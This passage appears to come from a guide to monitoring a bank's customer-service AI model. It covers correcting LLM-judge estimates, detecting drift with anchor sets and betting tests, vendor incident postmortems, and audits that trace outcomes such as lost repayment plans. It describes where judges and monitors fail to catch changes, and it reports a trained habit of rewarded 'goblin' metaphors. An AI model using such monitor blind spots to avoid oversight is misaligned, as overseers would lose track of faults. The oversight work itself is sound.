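Here *y* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of conversations the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of good and failed conversations with human labels. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for small samples. Scoring more conversations shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so the bank needs many good conversations with human labels.

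The judge may not be worth using for the estimate, since staff could label a random sample and count the failures. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the corrected judge needs fewer labels than this. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad conversations needs fewer only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. At the bank's 4% failure rate, it would have to be right about 97% of the time on both.

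In practice, judges often fail to meet the condition. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, met it, though one did on an easier benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only six of the 56 pairings reduced the number of human labels needed, and none did on questions with images. One model judged another's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many labels as direct human review.

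Those comparisons use the human labels only to measure the judge. If staff chose the labelled conversations at random, the same labels also give a direct estimate of the failure rate, and the bank can combine the two. It first uses earlier labels to turn each verdict into a predicted chance of failure, *gᵢ*. In the table of 400 conversations, 12.8 of the 32 flagged ones are real failures, so a flagged conversation has a 40% chance. One that the judge passes has a chance of about 0.9%. The bank then corrects the predictions with the new labels:

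failure rate = (1/*N*) × [Σ *gᵢ* + Σ (*yᵢ* − *gᵢ*)/*πᵢ*]

*N* is the number of conversations. The first sum covers all of them, and the second covers only those that staff labelled. As in the weighted sample, *yᵢ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is the chance of selecting conversation *i*.

Suppose the judge flags 32 of the day's 400 high-risk conversations, and its scores predict 16 failures in total. Staff label 100 of the 400 at random and find five failures, which alone would suggest 20 for the day. But those 100 happen to include 11 flagged conversations instead of the expected eight, so the judge's predictions for them add up to 5.2 failures. Staff therefore found about 0.2 fewer than predicted. Each labelled conversation represents four, so subtracting four times that difference from 16 gives a combined estimate of about 15 failures.

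Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this approach with simpler ones. Applied to ten days at the bank, with 4,000 high-risk conversations scored by the judge and 1,000 of them labelled at random, their formulas give these margins around the 4% failure rate:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Staff labels alone | ±1.2 |
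| Judge's rate, corrected with the TPR and FPR | ±2.3 |
| Judge's rate minus its average error on the labelled conversations | ±1.7 |
| Predictions corrected with the new labels | ±1.1 |

The best method is only slightly more precise than using the staff labels alone. The judge's scores for the other 3,000 conversations add about as much precision as 280 more staff labels, or 28 hours of reading. A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would add about as much as 1,100 more labels, so the bank may gain more from reducing false alarms than from scoring more conversations.

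Tests on real data show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues used human labels for a tenth of a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Their 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with a method that is equivalent in large samples to the one in the last row, and 76 to 96 points wide with the TPR and FPR correction. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested judges whose scores were only weakly related to workers' own ratings. Giving those scores full weight made estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as estimates from human labels alone. Tuning the weight removed the added variability, but the estimates were then barely more precise than those from human labels alone.

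The bank could estimate the overall failure rate from its random sample alone. It still needs the judge to identify the individual customers affected, because reading 100 of the 400 high-risk conversations finds only about four of the day's 16 failures, while the judge flags 13.

### When the corrections fail

The TPR and FPR correction still works if the labelled set contains a different share of failures from live traffic, so it suits a bank that searched for failures to train its judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the labelled share from 30% to 70% while the true share stayed near 51%. The correction stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while a rival method was off by up to 14 points. However, the labelled failures must be as hard for the judge to detect as those in live traffic. If the bank found most of them through failed tool calls, the judge may catch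 90% of those and far fewer of the failures that give no such signal.

The judge must also have the same error rates on the conversations it scores as on the labelled ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the difference. If the bank's judge wrongly flagged 10% of good hardship conversations, but the bank corrected its results using the 5% it measured elsewhere, a true failure rate of 4% would come out as 10.4%. The bank should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately in each stratum.

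Comparisons between versions are especially error-prone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where one was 4.8 points more accurate. Corrections that used the same judge error rates for both models put the more accurate one 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and the margins of error excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing the better model. A method like the one Chen and colleagues recommend, using separate labels for each model, correctly put the better model ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points. After a release, the bank therefore needs fresh labels for the new version's outputs, and it should make weaker claims when the net detection rate is low.

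Having people label a random sample of interactions guards against many of these problems. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a correction with one fixed pair of error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 points, while estimates that used human labels from a random sample had a bias below 0.3 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) finds that such estimates stay valid even when several judges make the same errors, because the judges affect only how many labels the bank needs.

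Checking an estimate repeatedly makes ordinary margins of error unreliable, as it does in an A/B test. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated 95% intervals after every conversation in simulated streams of 3,000, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only about 54% of streams. A method designed for repeated checks produced wider intervals, which contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of streams. The bank should use such a method if staff watch the estimate every day and act as soon as it looks bad.

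All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If staff miss one failure in five and never raise a false alarm, a true failure rate of 5% will be measured as about 4%, and labeling or scoring more conversations won't correct the error. The bank's main ways to detect such errors are expert audits and hidden test items. It should repeat both because reviewers' habits change and the judge can change too.

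## Detecting drift and finding its cause

Suppose the failure rate for the bank's high-risk journeys stays near 4% for months and then rises to 6% in one week. The assistant may have become worse. But harder requests, a stricter judge or a new rule about what counts as a failure could produce the same figure, and rolling back the assistant would fix none of those. Each cause has its own sign:

| What changed | Example at the bank | Typical sign | Check |
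|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | An airline collapses and its passengers dispute their fares | The mix of topics shifts, but the failure rate within each topic does not | Compare failure rates topic by topic |
| The assistant, or something it relies on | The supplier updates the model | The same request gets a different reply | Rerun fixed test prompts on a schedule |
| The judge | The judge's supplier updates its model | Old conversations get new scores | Rescore an anchor set |
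| Policy or criteria | The disputes team shortens its answer period | Staff would now label old conversations differently | Have experts relabel some old conversations under the current rules |

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of human-labelled interactions. Having the judge rescore it regularly shows whether the judge has changed. If the assistant and the judge run on the same supplier's model, one update can change both on the same day.

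A change of criteria should be the easiest cause to find, because the bank makes the change itself. But it means that results can't be compared directly with those from earlier months. When a new rule takes effect, experts can label the same 200 conversations under both the old rule and the new one. If 4% fail under the old rule and 6% under the new one, the whole rise is due to the new rule.

### What to track

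| Measure | Example | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of conversations on each topic and in each language | A new scam, product or season |
| Tool use | Share of disputes in which the assistant looks up the payment before it opens a case | A different model or prompt |
| Outcomes | Cases that the disputes team has to correct | Mistakes that don't show in the chat |
| Handoffs | Share of hardship conversations that go to staff | An assistant that gives up sooner, or harder requests |
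| Scores by stratum | Failure rate for each journey, from the judge and from staff | Any of the four causes |

Software can count tool calls and handoffs exactly in all 20,000 conversations, without a judge. If payment lookups fall overnight from 98% of disputes to 80%, the bank can start investigating before anyone has scored a reply.

Each measure needs a baseline. The bank could use the first four normal weeks after a full release, and compare Mondays with Mondays and paydays with paydays. The sampling rules and the judge have to stay the same throughout. After each deliberate change, the bank should set a new baseline but keep the old one, since a slow decline can look harmless if it compares each version only with the one before.

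OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slow change that no evaluation had flagged. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time, and it kept rising with later models. Investigators found the source by comparing strata. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures when it trained that personality.

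Removing the personality didn't solve the problem. During training, the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt as in replies with it, and GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used the words even more than GPT-5.4. A stratum with most of the failures is a good place to look for a cause, but the bank shouldn't assume that the fault is limited to that stratum.

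### Measuring a change in requests

The *total variation distance* measures how far a mix has moved. For each topic, take the difference between its old share *p* and its new share *q*, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the result:

distance = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|.

The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no topic in common. Suppose the airline's collapse changes the bank's high-risk conversations like this:

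| Topic | Baseline share | This week's share | Difference, in points | Failure rate in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 50% | 35% | −15 | 2% |
| Dispute with a seller | 20% | 40% | +20 | 8% |
| Arrears | 20% | 16% | −4 | 4% |
| Other hardship | 10% | 9% | −1 | 6% |

The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.20, which means a fifth of this week's conversations would have to move to another topic to restore the old mix. Chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.01 in an ordinary week and 0.03 on an ordinary day, so this is a real change.

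The overall failure rate rises from 4.0% to 5.1% even though the assistant handles each topic as well as before, because more customers now bring disputes with sellers, the kind it handles worst. The bank can remove this effect by applying this week's failure rate for each topic to the baseline topic shares, which gives 4.0% again. The version hasn't changed, so the bank has no reason to roll it back. But four more customers a day get a bad result, so improving how the assistant handles these disputes is still worthwhile.

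Requests can also shift harmlessly, for example when questions about opening hours double before a public holiday. The distance depends on the topics the bank has chosen, so a new scam that falls under "card fraud" leaves it at zero, even if the assistant mishandles every case.

### Rerunning fixed test prompts

To detect a change in the assistant itself, the bank can rerun the same 60 test prompts every night, five times each, with the same accounts and date. Ordinary code should check the results, because a model used as a judge could change too. For the same reason, scripted customer messages are safer than messages from a model simulating a customer.

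The bank should run the set in two forms, one with the system prompt and documents frozen and one with the live versions. If results get worse in both, the supplier's model or servers have probably changed. If they get worse only in the live form, the cause is more likely one of the bank's own edits.

A nightly set detects only large changes quickly. If the assistant normally fails 2% of the 300 runs, the number of failures will be between 2 and 11 on about 96% of nights.

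Cheaper tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 endpoints (addresses through which customers reach a hosted model). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and some providers return the highest of these probabilities. They vary even between identical requests, because each request shares a computer with others and may go to different hardware. The researchers therefore averaged the probabilities from several requests in each period and checked whether the averages differed by more than they would if the requests were randomly shuffled between periods.

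Six of the ten providers showed 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return the probabilities this method needs.

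*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which a model is about equally likely to produce either of two tokens, since even a slight change to the model tends to make one of them dominate. The researchers sampled each of 53 endpoints 50 times as a baseline and then three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent when the total variation distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion. The bank could run either method hourly and start its full set of test prompts whenever one detects a change.

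### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If the bank runs an ordinary test at 5% significance on fresh data each day and nothing has changed, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). At 1% significance, the chance is 26%. Staff who investigate several false alarms will soon start to ignore all alarms.

Many monitoring dashboards make this worse by repeating the test on the latest stretch of data each time a new item arrives. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on 60 streams of judge scores in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them. When Li introduced a change, the test seemed to detect it quickly, but in 16 of 60 streams the alarm came before the change.

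### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A sequential test stays valid no matter how often anyone checks the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the gambler starts with £1 and bets that the failure rate in high-risk conversations has risen from 4% to 8%. Each time staff label a conversation, the gambler's money changes:

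- After a failure it doubles, because a failure is twice as likely at 8% as at 4%.
- After a good conversation it shrinks to 95.8% of what it was, because a good conversation is slightly less likely (92% against 96%).

If the rate is still 4%, the game is fair, since 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1. The gambler can get lucky for a while but can't expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money *ever* reaches £20 is at most one in 20, even if the bank checks after every conversation. If the rate is really 8%, the money grows by about 1.6% per conversation and reaches £20 after about 200 conversations, or two days of staff labels.

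This gambler has a weakness. If nothing changes for three months, the money dwindles to almost nothing, and a real change then takes a long time to show. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a detector that avoids this. A new gambler with £1 joins at every conversation, and the detector adds up everyone's money:

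new total = (1 + old total) × multiplier.

The total now grows even when nothing changes, so the alarm level has to be higher. If the bank sets it at £9,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 9,000 conversations, or 90 days at 100 labels a day. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm typically comes within two or three days. A higher level would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change, a trade-off no method avoids.

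The odds are fair only if the baseline is right. If the baseline was set too low and the true rate was 5% all along, the gambler profits and eventually raises a false alarm. One remedy is to leave some slack, for example by betting against the claim that the rate is at most 5%. Zhou and colleagues instead compare each new observation with a set of examples from before the monitoring began. Their guarantee holds only as that set becomes large, but in their experiments 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control.

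Their gambler can also change what it bets on. For example, a language model might detect that recent messages often mention a parcel firm and bet that the next one will too. It must place the bet before it sees that message, and it must not have seen the baseline examples. On three datasets, including one from software that drafts doctors' notes, these adaptive detectors found changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. They suit unforeseen changes, but they react to any difference, harmful or not, so the bank would still have to check whether customers were getting worse answers.

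The calculation above treats conversations as independent, which they often aren't. A customer who returns five times about one mishandled dispute produces five failures from a single fault. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing whether each observation has changed given what came before it. The simplest precaution for the bank is to count each customer at most once a week.

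### Telling a changed judge from a changed assistant

A betting test on the judge's scores detects that something has changed, but the judge may be what changed. Li's method adds a second test that only the judge can affect:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label 200 items. These are the anchor set, and neither the items nor the labels change afterwards.
2. A cheap judge scores every new item.
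3. A better, more expensive judge scores a random 30% of them, and its scores correct the cheap judge's. A betting test for each criterion in each stratum looks for a fall in quality of more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. After every five new items, the expensive judge also rescores one anchor, picked at random.
5. A second betting test watches the gap between those scores and the human labels. It looks for movement in either direction, since a judge can become more lenient or more severe.
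6. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the quality test (the *guard window*), the method blames the judge. If only the quality test raises an alarm and the guard window passes, it blames the system.

If the bank's assistant begins to open cases for the wrong payments, new conversations get lower scores but the old ones in the anchor set don't. A change in the judge affects the scores of both. The guard window is needed because a stricter judge may lower the scores of new conversations enough to set off the quality test before the anchor test has enough evidence to detect the change.

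Li tested the method on two sets of human-rated items, one of replies from AI assistants and one of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. For the new judge version, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. For the new prompt, Li told the same model to mark more strictly.

| What changed | Result with assistant replies | Result with summaries |
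|---|---|---|
| Judge version | Detected in 60 of 60 streams | Detected in 50 of 60 |
| Judge prompt, with a guard window of 300 items | Judge blamed in 110 of 120 | Judge blamed in all 120 |
| System only | System blamed in 41 of 60, missed in 17 | System blamed in 56 of 60, missed in 2 |
| Nothing, with the ordinary rolling test | False alarm in 75% | False alarm in 67% |
| Nothing, with the anchor test | False alarm in 3% | False alarm in 3% |

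The method never attributed the effect of the new judge version to the system. Li acknowledges that this result was partly built in, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the quality test detects only drops in scores. The stricter prompt was the harder test. With a guard window of 50 items instead of 300, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 streams of assistant replies.

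In half of those 120 streams, the system had also become worse. The method attributes the problem to the judge whenever both tests raise an alarm close together. Li counts that as correct because the quality test is unreliable while its judge is changing. A bank that gets this result must therefore repair the judge and then rescore recent conversations. Otherwise it could dismiss a real fault in the assistant as a problem with the judge.

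The method is unreliable with few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, it detected the new judge version in 7% of streams. In another experiment with so few anchors, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the system. Even with the full set, it took a median of 498 items to detect the new version, which would be a little over a day of the bank's high-risk conversations.

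The full set-up costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything, or up to 73% with the longer guard window. A version costing 21% as much missed most faults in the system. At Li's prices, scoring all 20,000 conversations would cost the bank $31 a day with the expensive judge and about $20 with the full set-up, for items of about 600 tokens. Real traces are longer, but even at ten times the price, either option would probably cost less than the ten hours a day that staff spend labelling. The bank might as well use the expensive judge on every high-risk conversation and save money elsewhere.

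Anchor labels also become outdated. If the disputes team shortens its answer period, an anchor that staff once passed may fail under the new rule, and a judge that correctly applies that rule will appear to have drifted. The bank has to relabel the affected anchors whenever a policy changes. Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that has changed only on hardship.

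### When an unchanged judge becomes less accurate

A judge's scores can start to diverge from people's even if the judge is unchanged, because the cases it scores have changed. For example, it might easily recognise a mishandled card fraud case but assess claims against a bankrupt airline poorly. An anchor set won't reveal this, since the judge scores the old cases exactly as before.

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with 600 German and English conversations from online shopping. People had rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict the average rating. In each stream of 500 messages, the mix of ratings changed abruptly after item 214. Software rewrote the judge's prompt at six scheduled points, using the human ratings collected so far. It made no changes between items 163 and 265, so the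 judge's prompt was the same just before and just after the shift.

The table follows one method, which rewrote only the scoring criteria, in one type of stream. The errors are medians of three runs:

| Items | What had happened | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214 | Four scheduled rewrites | 0.37 | 58% lower |
| 215–265 | The cases changed and the judge did not | 0.66 | 12% higher |
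| 266–417 | One more rewrite | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500 | A second rewrite | 0.52 | 25% lower |

Rewriting the criteria made the judge much better on the early cases, but right after the shift it did worse than with its original prompt. The criteria may have become too specialised, although the experiment doesn't prove that. All 12 combinations of judge and method lost some of their lead over the original prompt after the shift. By the end, all of them beat it again, most by less than before.

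Kleinkop and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors became too large. For the method in the table, checking the last 20 ratings against a strict limit cut the error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 but required more frequent rewrites. Seven of the eight settings they tried did at least as well as the fixed schedule.

The bank would probably get worse results than these, because the software received a human rating for every item immediately, while the bank gets 100 labels a day for high-risk conversations and may learn about a failed repayment plan months later. The experiment also used a single dataset and few repetitions. Still, it suggests that when the mix of requests shifts by 0.20 on the distance measure, staff should label a fresh random sample of the topics that grew and measure the judge's error rates again, even if the assistant is working perfectly.

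### Faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, shows how long a fault can last at a company with extensive tests. All three issues were in the systems that run the Claude models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse replies to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September, and on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September |
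| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change to the code that picks each token, which exposed a compiler bug | 25 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Anthropic's notice at the time covered only part of this. In the notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic said that one model had been worse for some requests for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August. The first fault lasted at least 30 days.

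Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The results were also noisy. At the bank, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect two or three of the 300 nightly test runs. Even if all of them failed, the number of failures would rise from about six to about eight, well within its normal range.

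Three faults were also active at once and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so reports contradicted each other. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

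The average understated how badly some users were affected, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one misrouted message. The bank should therefore count customers with repeated failures as well as total failures, and record in each trace which model version and server produced the reply, if the supplier provides this.

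Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and committed to running evaluations continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a pre-deployment test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were different, but some of the same difficulties recurred. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect again looked random. Anthropic could not reproduce the memory bug at first, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The company now wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers.

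OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025 and found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the complaints to changed use and smaller defects. More sessions had grown so long that Codex had to summarise them and continue from the summary, and tests showed that performance fell with each summary. Users had also connected more tools. The defects included some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch language mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions.

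The team narrowed the search by removing more than 60 optional settings and moving all staff to the customers' set-up. It linked users' reports to the exact hardware involved and reran evaluations on every recent version. It also ruled out some possible causes, such as two extra line breaks that had been added to every request but made no difference. A bank that stopped at the first change it found might have removed those line breaks and ended its investigation without finding the cause.

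### After an alarm

Suppose a colleague edits the bank's system prompt on Monday morning. The assistant then starts wrongly telling joint account holders that only the first-named holder can dispute a payment. The error affects 5% of high-risk conversations, or 20 a day, and the betting test raises an alarm on Thursday evening.

1. *Confirm.* Staff check that no traces are missing and rescore the whole anchor set, which hasn't moved. They then read 50 of the week's flagged conversations and 50 unflagged ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. The failures are real.
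2. *Locate.* An analyst compares failure rates by topic, account type, version and hour. The additional failures all concern joint accounts and start on Monday, just after the edit. Engineers rerun some of the failed requests with the old prompt, which works, and then remove the new lines one at a time until they find the one responsible. Anthropic found its harmful line about the length of replies in the same way.
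3. *Contain.* The bank returns disputes to the previous version, or passes joint accounts to staff. When the harm is severe, it should do this as soon as the alarm is confirmed and look for the cause afterwards. It keeps the faulty version and its traces as evidence.
4. *Correct.* The colleague rewrites the line. Testers run the new prompt on joint-account scenarios that the colleague hasn't seen, and the bank releases it in stages like any other change.
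5. *Help those affected.* The fault has reached about 80 customers since Monday. A judge that catches 80% of failures would have flagged only 64 of them, so staff list every joint-account dispute since the edit and read them all. They reopen the disputes that customers gave up and make sure nobody loses money because of a missed deadline. Anthropic reset usage limits for all of Claude Code's subscribers after its 2026 faults, which spared it from working out who had suffered. A bank can't settle disputes that way.
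6. *Add a scenario.* The second-named holder of a joint account reports a payment, and the assistant has to open the case. Testers add this to the release set and the nightly prompts, along with a version in which the first-named holder made the payment and the assistant has to ask about it before it opens anything.

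## Auditing the journeys where failure does most harm

Staff could find the joint-account fault by reading conversations, because each affected one contained a wrong statement. Other faults don't show in the conversation. Suppose the assistant tells a customer in arrears that a repayment plan of £60 a month will start on 1 November, but the plan never reaches the lending system. The judge and the staff reviewer both pass the conversation. The customer finds out in December, when missed payments appear on their credit report.

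The bank already oversamples its high-risk conversations, but reading more chats won't reveal that a plan doesn't exist. In a behavioural audit, staff deliberately look for rare situations, follow each case to its real outcome, and question the criteria that reviewers and judges apply. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data is easy to get, as a major obstacle to good monitoring. The bank can easily get its chat records, but finding out what happened to a hardship customer three months later takes work.

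### Ranking the journeys

An audit takes weeks, so the bank has to choose. It can score each journey from 1 to 5 for how severe an error would be, how hard it would be to reverse and how likely it is to go unnoticed, then multiply the three scores:

| Journey | Severity | Hard to reverse | Likely to go unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment plan for a customer in arrears | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
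| Transfer by a customer whom a fraudster may be coaching | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |
| Disputed card payment | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Account closure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Question about opening hours | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These scores are judgements, and staff from collections and complaints should help to set them. The ranking leaves out frequency because random sampling already finds common faults. Multiplying the scores can rank a disastrous error low if customers would notice it quickly, so the bank should audit every journey that scores 5 for severity, even if its combined score is low.

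### An audit of the hardship journey

The auditors write down their questions and pass conditions before they look at any evidence, because once people know why something failed, they find it easy to decide that the failure doesn't count.

| Question | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Does every customer who hears that a plan exists have one? | The lending system holds a matching plan within one working day, in every case |
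| Does the assistant recognise hardship when a customer only hints at it? | It mentions the help available in at least 19 of 20 test conversations |
| Do customers reach a person after a handoff? | At least 95% do so the same day, and nobody waits more than two days |
| Do the bank's own criteria describe a good result? | None; the auditors report whatever they find |

They then gather three kinds of evidence. Twelve people from other departments act as *test customers* and hold 40 conversations in the live app, at different hours and on different days, using accounts opened for the purpose. The bank leaves these accounts out of its reports to credit agencies and doesn't tell the hardship team which they are, since the team might handle them with extra care. One test customer agrees a plan on a Sunday afternoon, and the lending system still has no record of it by Tuesday.

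The auditors also check whether the lending system contains every plan that the assistant announced to real customers in the past 13 weeks. Of the 2,730 plans, 260 are missing, and the assistant announced all 260 between 8 pm on a Saturday and 8 pm the next day.

Finally, they interview staff. A collections agent mentions people often ring about a plan "from the app" that the agent can't find. The agents had assumed these customers had misunderstood, so they set up new plans and reported nothing.

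The cause is a time limit. A member of staff has to approve each plan within 12 hours, or the request expires. A request sent late on a Monday evening is still open when the hardship team returns at 8 am, but one sent on Sunday afternoon expires before anyone sees it, because the team doesn't work on Sundays. The safe default worked, since no plan took effect without approval, but nobody had arranged to tell the customer that the request had expired.

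The bank's other checks had little chance of finding this. In the test copy of its systems, a script approved every request immediately, so the scenarios passed. Staff who read a quarter of the high-risk conversations would have seen about five of the 20 affected ones each week and passed them, because each trace ended with a request correctly sent. Reopening 20 random high-risk conversations after a month would have had about a 13% chance of including an affected one. The criterion was also wrong. The judge checked whether the assistant gave the amount and the start date, which the assistant did even though nobody had approved the plan.

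A panel from outside the product team decides which cases pass. It could consist of someone from complaints, someone from lending policy and a debt adviser from a charity. They judge each case separately before discussing it. The product team may correct facts in the draft report but may not change the verdicts.

For each finding, the report gives the evidence, the number of customers affected, the person responsible for the repair and a deadline. In this case, the assistant must write that it has *requested* a plan, and requests must stay open until someone answers. Staff also contact all 260 customers, refund their fees and correct their credit records. The auditors then retest the repair themselves with cases that the engineers haven't seen, such as a request sent before a bank holiday.

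### Testing the product that people use

The Sunday fault existed only in the live service, because the test copy had no human approval queue. Outside auditors often face a similar problem. They may access a model through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, while the public uses an app with extra instructions, tools and safeguards.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, outside auditors tested how well AI products answered voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reports interim results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the research from the company Dewey Digital. The researchers took common searches from Google's autocomplete and entered them word for word into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features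 of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The second figure is the better measure of harm, and the bank should likewise count errors that would change what a customer does separately from other errors. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When the voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

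Gardner doesn't say in the summary whether the researchers used the public apps or the APIs. The choice between them caused a dispute in 2024, when testers put voters' questions to several models through APIs and their experts rated half of the answers inaccurate.

A spokesperson for Meta, which made one of the models, said the study "analyzed the wrong Meta product" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, Quartz reported. The testers pointed out in the Las Vegas Sun that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2.

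For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, through both the chat product and the closest matching API. They repeated each question five times in fresh sessions, and submitted it to both interfaces within seconds of each other so that an update would be unlikely to affect only one. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were more consistent. The researchers tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the API's settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap.

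These results suggest that an API test often makes a product look better than it is. But the researchers mostly asked about general knowledge and reasoning, and they switched off web search wherever they could. On voting questions, an API test could make an app look worse than it is if the app has a safeguard that sends voters to an official website and the API lacks it. Auditors who use both interfaces should therefore report a separate error rate for each.

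Claude was also due to change in October, the month of the voting sample. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin answering questions about polling places and voter identification later that month. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chat interfaces, notes that companies make many updates without announcing them, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Auditors should therefore record the date, the interface and the visible version with every answer.

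Auditors sometimes have to test a copy of a product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) treats this as reasonable when they can't send questions to the product automatically and don't have time to do it by hand. They should first run a small manual audit of the real product to check that the copy behaves similarly. Under the framework, auditors shouldn't judge an imperfect copy on anything that the product's guardrails should catch. The bank owns its app, so it doesn't need to audit a copy.

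### Audits of health chatbots

In February 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an audit of a consumer product that OpenAI had launched the month before. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was.

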